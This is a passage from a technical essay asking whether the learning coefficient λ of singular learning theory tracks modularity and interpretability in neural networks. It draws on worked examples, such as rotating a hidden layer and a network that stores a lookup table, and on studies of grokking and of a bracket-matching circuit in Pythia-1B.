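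Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues extend the argument to weak connections by measuring λ at a loss tolerance ε instead of in the limit ε → 0. By their estimate, a connection of strength w, with w between √ε and 1, removes a fraction 1 − 2·log w/log ε of the freedom that a connection of strength 1 removes. At ε = 10⁻⁸, a connection of strength 0.01 removes half as much, and one weaker than 0.0001 removes nothing. The estimate assumes that different connections impose independent constraints. The researchers expect such independence to be rare in practice.

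### What the argument leaves out

The comparison holds the connections between modules fixed, but a network can change them during training. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues say they have not worked out how this affects λ, so they cannot conclude that modular networks reliably have lower values. They claim only that modularity is linked to lower λ when all else is equal, and they accept that real tasks may have no modular solutions with low loss.

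In the example, the modular network loses its advantage if k can vary. Because this network has no connection, k must stay at zero, which adds 1/2 to its λ and brings it to 3/2. In the connected network, k can compensate for a change in a, but the loss still constrains three combinations of weights, so λ is also 3/2.

The modular network's advantage returns if the architecture uses k² as the connection strength. Keeping k at zero then adds only 1/4 to λ, so the modular network has λ = 5/4, against 3/2 for the other network. Whether modularity lowers λ therefore depends on how the architecture represents an absent connection. These two networks also compute different functions. Two solutions that compute the same function and both meet the full-rank condition have equal λ, however modular they are.

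Later experiments have tested related ideas, but no published study appears to compare λ between modular and non-modular networks. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) rewrite each layer's activations along new directions, dropping those that don't affect later layers and choosing the rest so that each should interact with few directions in the next layer. On a modular-addition transformer and a small image classifier, the method found more features that matter to the computation, with sparser interactions, than principal component analysis did. On two small language models, it did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability.

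Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, asked whether degeneracy aligns with individual neurons. They trained networks of increasing width to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, and counted how many directions in weight space they had to keep to preserve performance. Each added neuron brought 21 weights, but required about 10.8 more directions while the network was narrower than its teacher and only 1.7 once it was wider. Three methods that delete individual weights or neurons, however, had to keep more weights as the width grew. The unneeded directions seem to combine weights from many neurons, so someone inspecting one neuron at a time would miss them. On images of handwritten digits, the number of directions needed continued to grow with width. Matveev and colleagues count directions of high curvature and do not estimate λ.

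### Rotating a layer

The learning coefficient λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of weight coordinates, but an algorithm's readability can depend on which quantities individual neurons represent. The argument against a link between low λ and readability starts from this difference.

A network with two inputs, two linear hidden neurons and two outputs has to copy x1 to the first output and x2 to the second. In the tidy solution, each hidden neuron carries one input. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees makes the neurons carry (x1 − x2)/√2 and (x1 + x2)/√2 instead. Applying the opposite rotation to the output weights keeps the outputs the same.

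This pair of rotations preserves the loss, distances and volumes across the whole weight space, as relabelling the numbers does in modular addition, so the two solutions share λ, m and the constant c. The loss constrains the four entries of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs, so λ = 2 for both.

Deleting a neuron tests whether the neurons have separate jobs, and the two networks give different results. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, deleting the first neuron of the tidy network causes a mean squared error of 1 on the first output and 0 on the second. Deleting the first neuron of the scrambled network makes both outputs equal to (x1 + x2)/2, which causes a mean squared error of 1/2 on each. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, a random rotation would spread every quantity over all of them.

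The same holds for any invertible mixing of the hidden neurons in a deep linear network. Hitchcock and Hoogland compute λ for such networks from the layer sizes and the ranks of products of successive weight matrices, and mixing the neurons changes neither. In a transformer's attention head, the value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, so the head's internal value vectors can be mixed in the same way.

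A ReLU layer allows less scrambling, because rotating the inputs to the ReLUs usually changes the function. Neurons can always be reordered or rescaled by positive factors, but neither change stops a neuron from doing a separate job. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an exception, in which neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs can be partly mixed. The rotation argument therefore applies to linear parts of a network and to groups of neurons that switch on together, but not to every layer.

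A reader can also look for a rotation that undoes the scrambling. Saha and colleagues did this with recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the tanh activation function, disabling groups of neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 after they searched for a suitable rotation, and to 0.47 with more general linear maps. The networks had partly separate components for the two tasks, but these didn't correspond to separate groups of neurons.

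If such a search counts as reading, the tidy and scrambled networks are equally readable, so their equal λ is not evidence against a link between low λ and readability. The multiplying network is still evidence against it, because solution A has fewer parts than solution B, with two squares instead of three, yet both have λ = 3/2.

### A table that people can read

Networks that store a table also show that an algorithm can be legible without a low λ. Suppose a network has one ReLU unit for each pair of numbers modulo 53, which makes 2,809 units. The unit for the pair (3, 5) receives 1 if a = 3, another 1 if b = 5, and a bias of −1.5. It is active only when both match, and its output weights then produce the answer 8.

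Each unit has a single function that can be described in one line, and deleting a unit breaks the answer for one pair only. Yet λ is very high, because changing the output weights alone can adjust every output for every pair independently. With squared error on the full table, λ is therefore 74,438.5, half the number of outputs in the table. It would be the same if the answers were random.

The parts of this network have separate jobs, and there is an explanation of it that predicts the effects of interventions. But the network has many parts, and if the answers are random, the full explanation is 2,809 lines long. A person can read any one of those lines but would not learn much from reading them all.

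The example also shows structure that λ misses. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that λ measures degeneracy over the entire data distribution. Its method instead looks for directions in weight space that can be removed on some inputs without affecting the output. In the table network, only one of the 2,809 units matters for any given input, so the network is easy to follow one input at a time, but λ still reflects the constraints from every unit.

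A network that learns to memorise through training need not store its table so neatly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) suggests that memorising networks store their answers in many overlapping features, which would make the table hard to find. A network with a high λ can therefore contain either a readable table or an unreadable one.

Fourier networks had lower estimates of λ than networks that memorised tables, but researchers had to reverse-engineer their algorithm, even though it has a short explanation. A neuron that follows a cosine wave is active for about half of the numbers, so a list of the inputs that activate it doesn't reveal its purpose.

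After Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric algorithm, they could measure its development during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that the circuit grew gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still near chance. A low λ would not have revealed the algorithm they needed to make this measurement.

### Superposition during grokking

Very few studies have measured λ alongside anything related to interpretability. Bereska and colleagues compared λ with a measure of superposition in one network as it learned addition modulo 53.

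To count features, they first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a larger dictionary. Let p_i be item i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i·log p_i

Two items with equal shares give F = 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give F ≈ 1.4. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and values above 1 mean features must share neurons.

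The network had a 12-dimensional embedding for each input and 48 hidden neurons. It trained on 40% of the pairs for 25,000 steps, and the researchers saved a copy every 250 steps. The estimate of λ rose early in training and then declined smoothly. The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. The two measures correlated at 0.908 across the run.

Both measures therefore fell as the network went from memorising to generalising, but at different rates. The correlation mainly reflects this one shared decline, since the measurements come from successive copies of a single network, trained with one random seed, and are not independent evidence. With the sampler's settings of nβ = 2 and γ = 5, a direction with curvature 2.5 contributes only 1/4 to the estimate of λ, so the estimate could also fall because the loss became flatter.

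Even a perfect correlation between λ and F wouldn't show that λ tracks legibility, because rotating a layer's activations changes neither. If the autoencoder's weights are rotated to match, each dictionary item keeps the same activations, so F stays the same even though every neuron now carries a different mixture of features. Bereska and colleagues list rotation as one reason a neuron may respond to several unrelated features, even without superposition.

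Bereska and colleagues also experimented with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Earlier work had found that dropout makes individual neurons respond to more features, because the network has to store each feature in several places. In their experiments, dropout reduced the number of effective features, F, by up to half. A lower F can therefore go together with neurons that are harder to read. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way, since it depends on the quality and size of the autoencoder.

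### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

In a larger study, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined how the language model Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets. They used interventions to find a five-stage circuit independently of the loss geometry. They then measured the loss geometry of all 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks at 154 points in training, and compared it with how much the predictions changed when they disabled each component.

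At this scale, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues therefore allowed only weight changes small enough to preserve them. When a component's total curvature changed between successive checkpoints, its causal effect tended to change too, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. But most of this agreement came from a trend across the whole model.

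A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more informative about individual components. It tracked changes in causal effect across the whole model, but not the continued growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

They also changed pairs of components together. The part of the loss that depended on both changes tracked the extra effect of disabling both components at once. This supports one premise of the modularity argument, that interactions between parts are reflected in the loss geometry, but it doesn't test whether fewer interactions lower the model's λ.

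The study measures how much a component matters, but a component can have tightly constrained weights and a large effect on the output without anyone knowing what it computes. To find out what the components of the bracket circuit compute, Ji and colleagues still had to look for quantities such as the current nesting depth in the activations and intervene on them.
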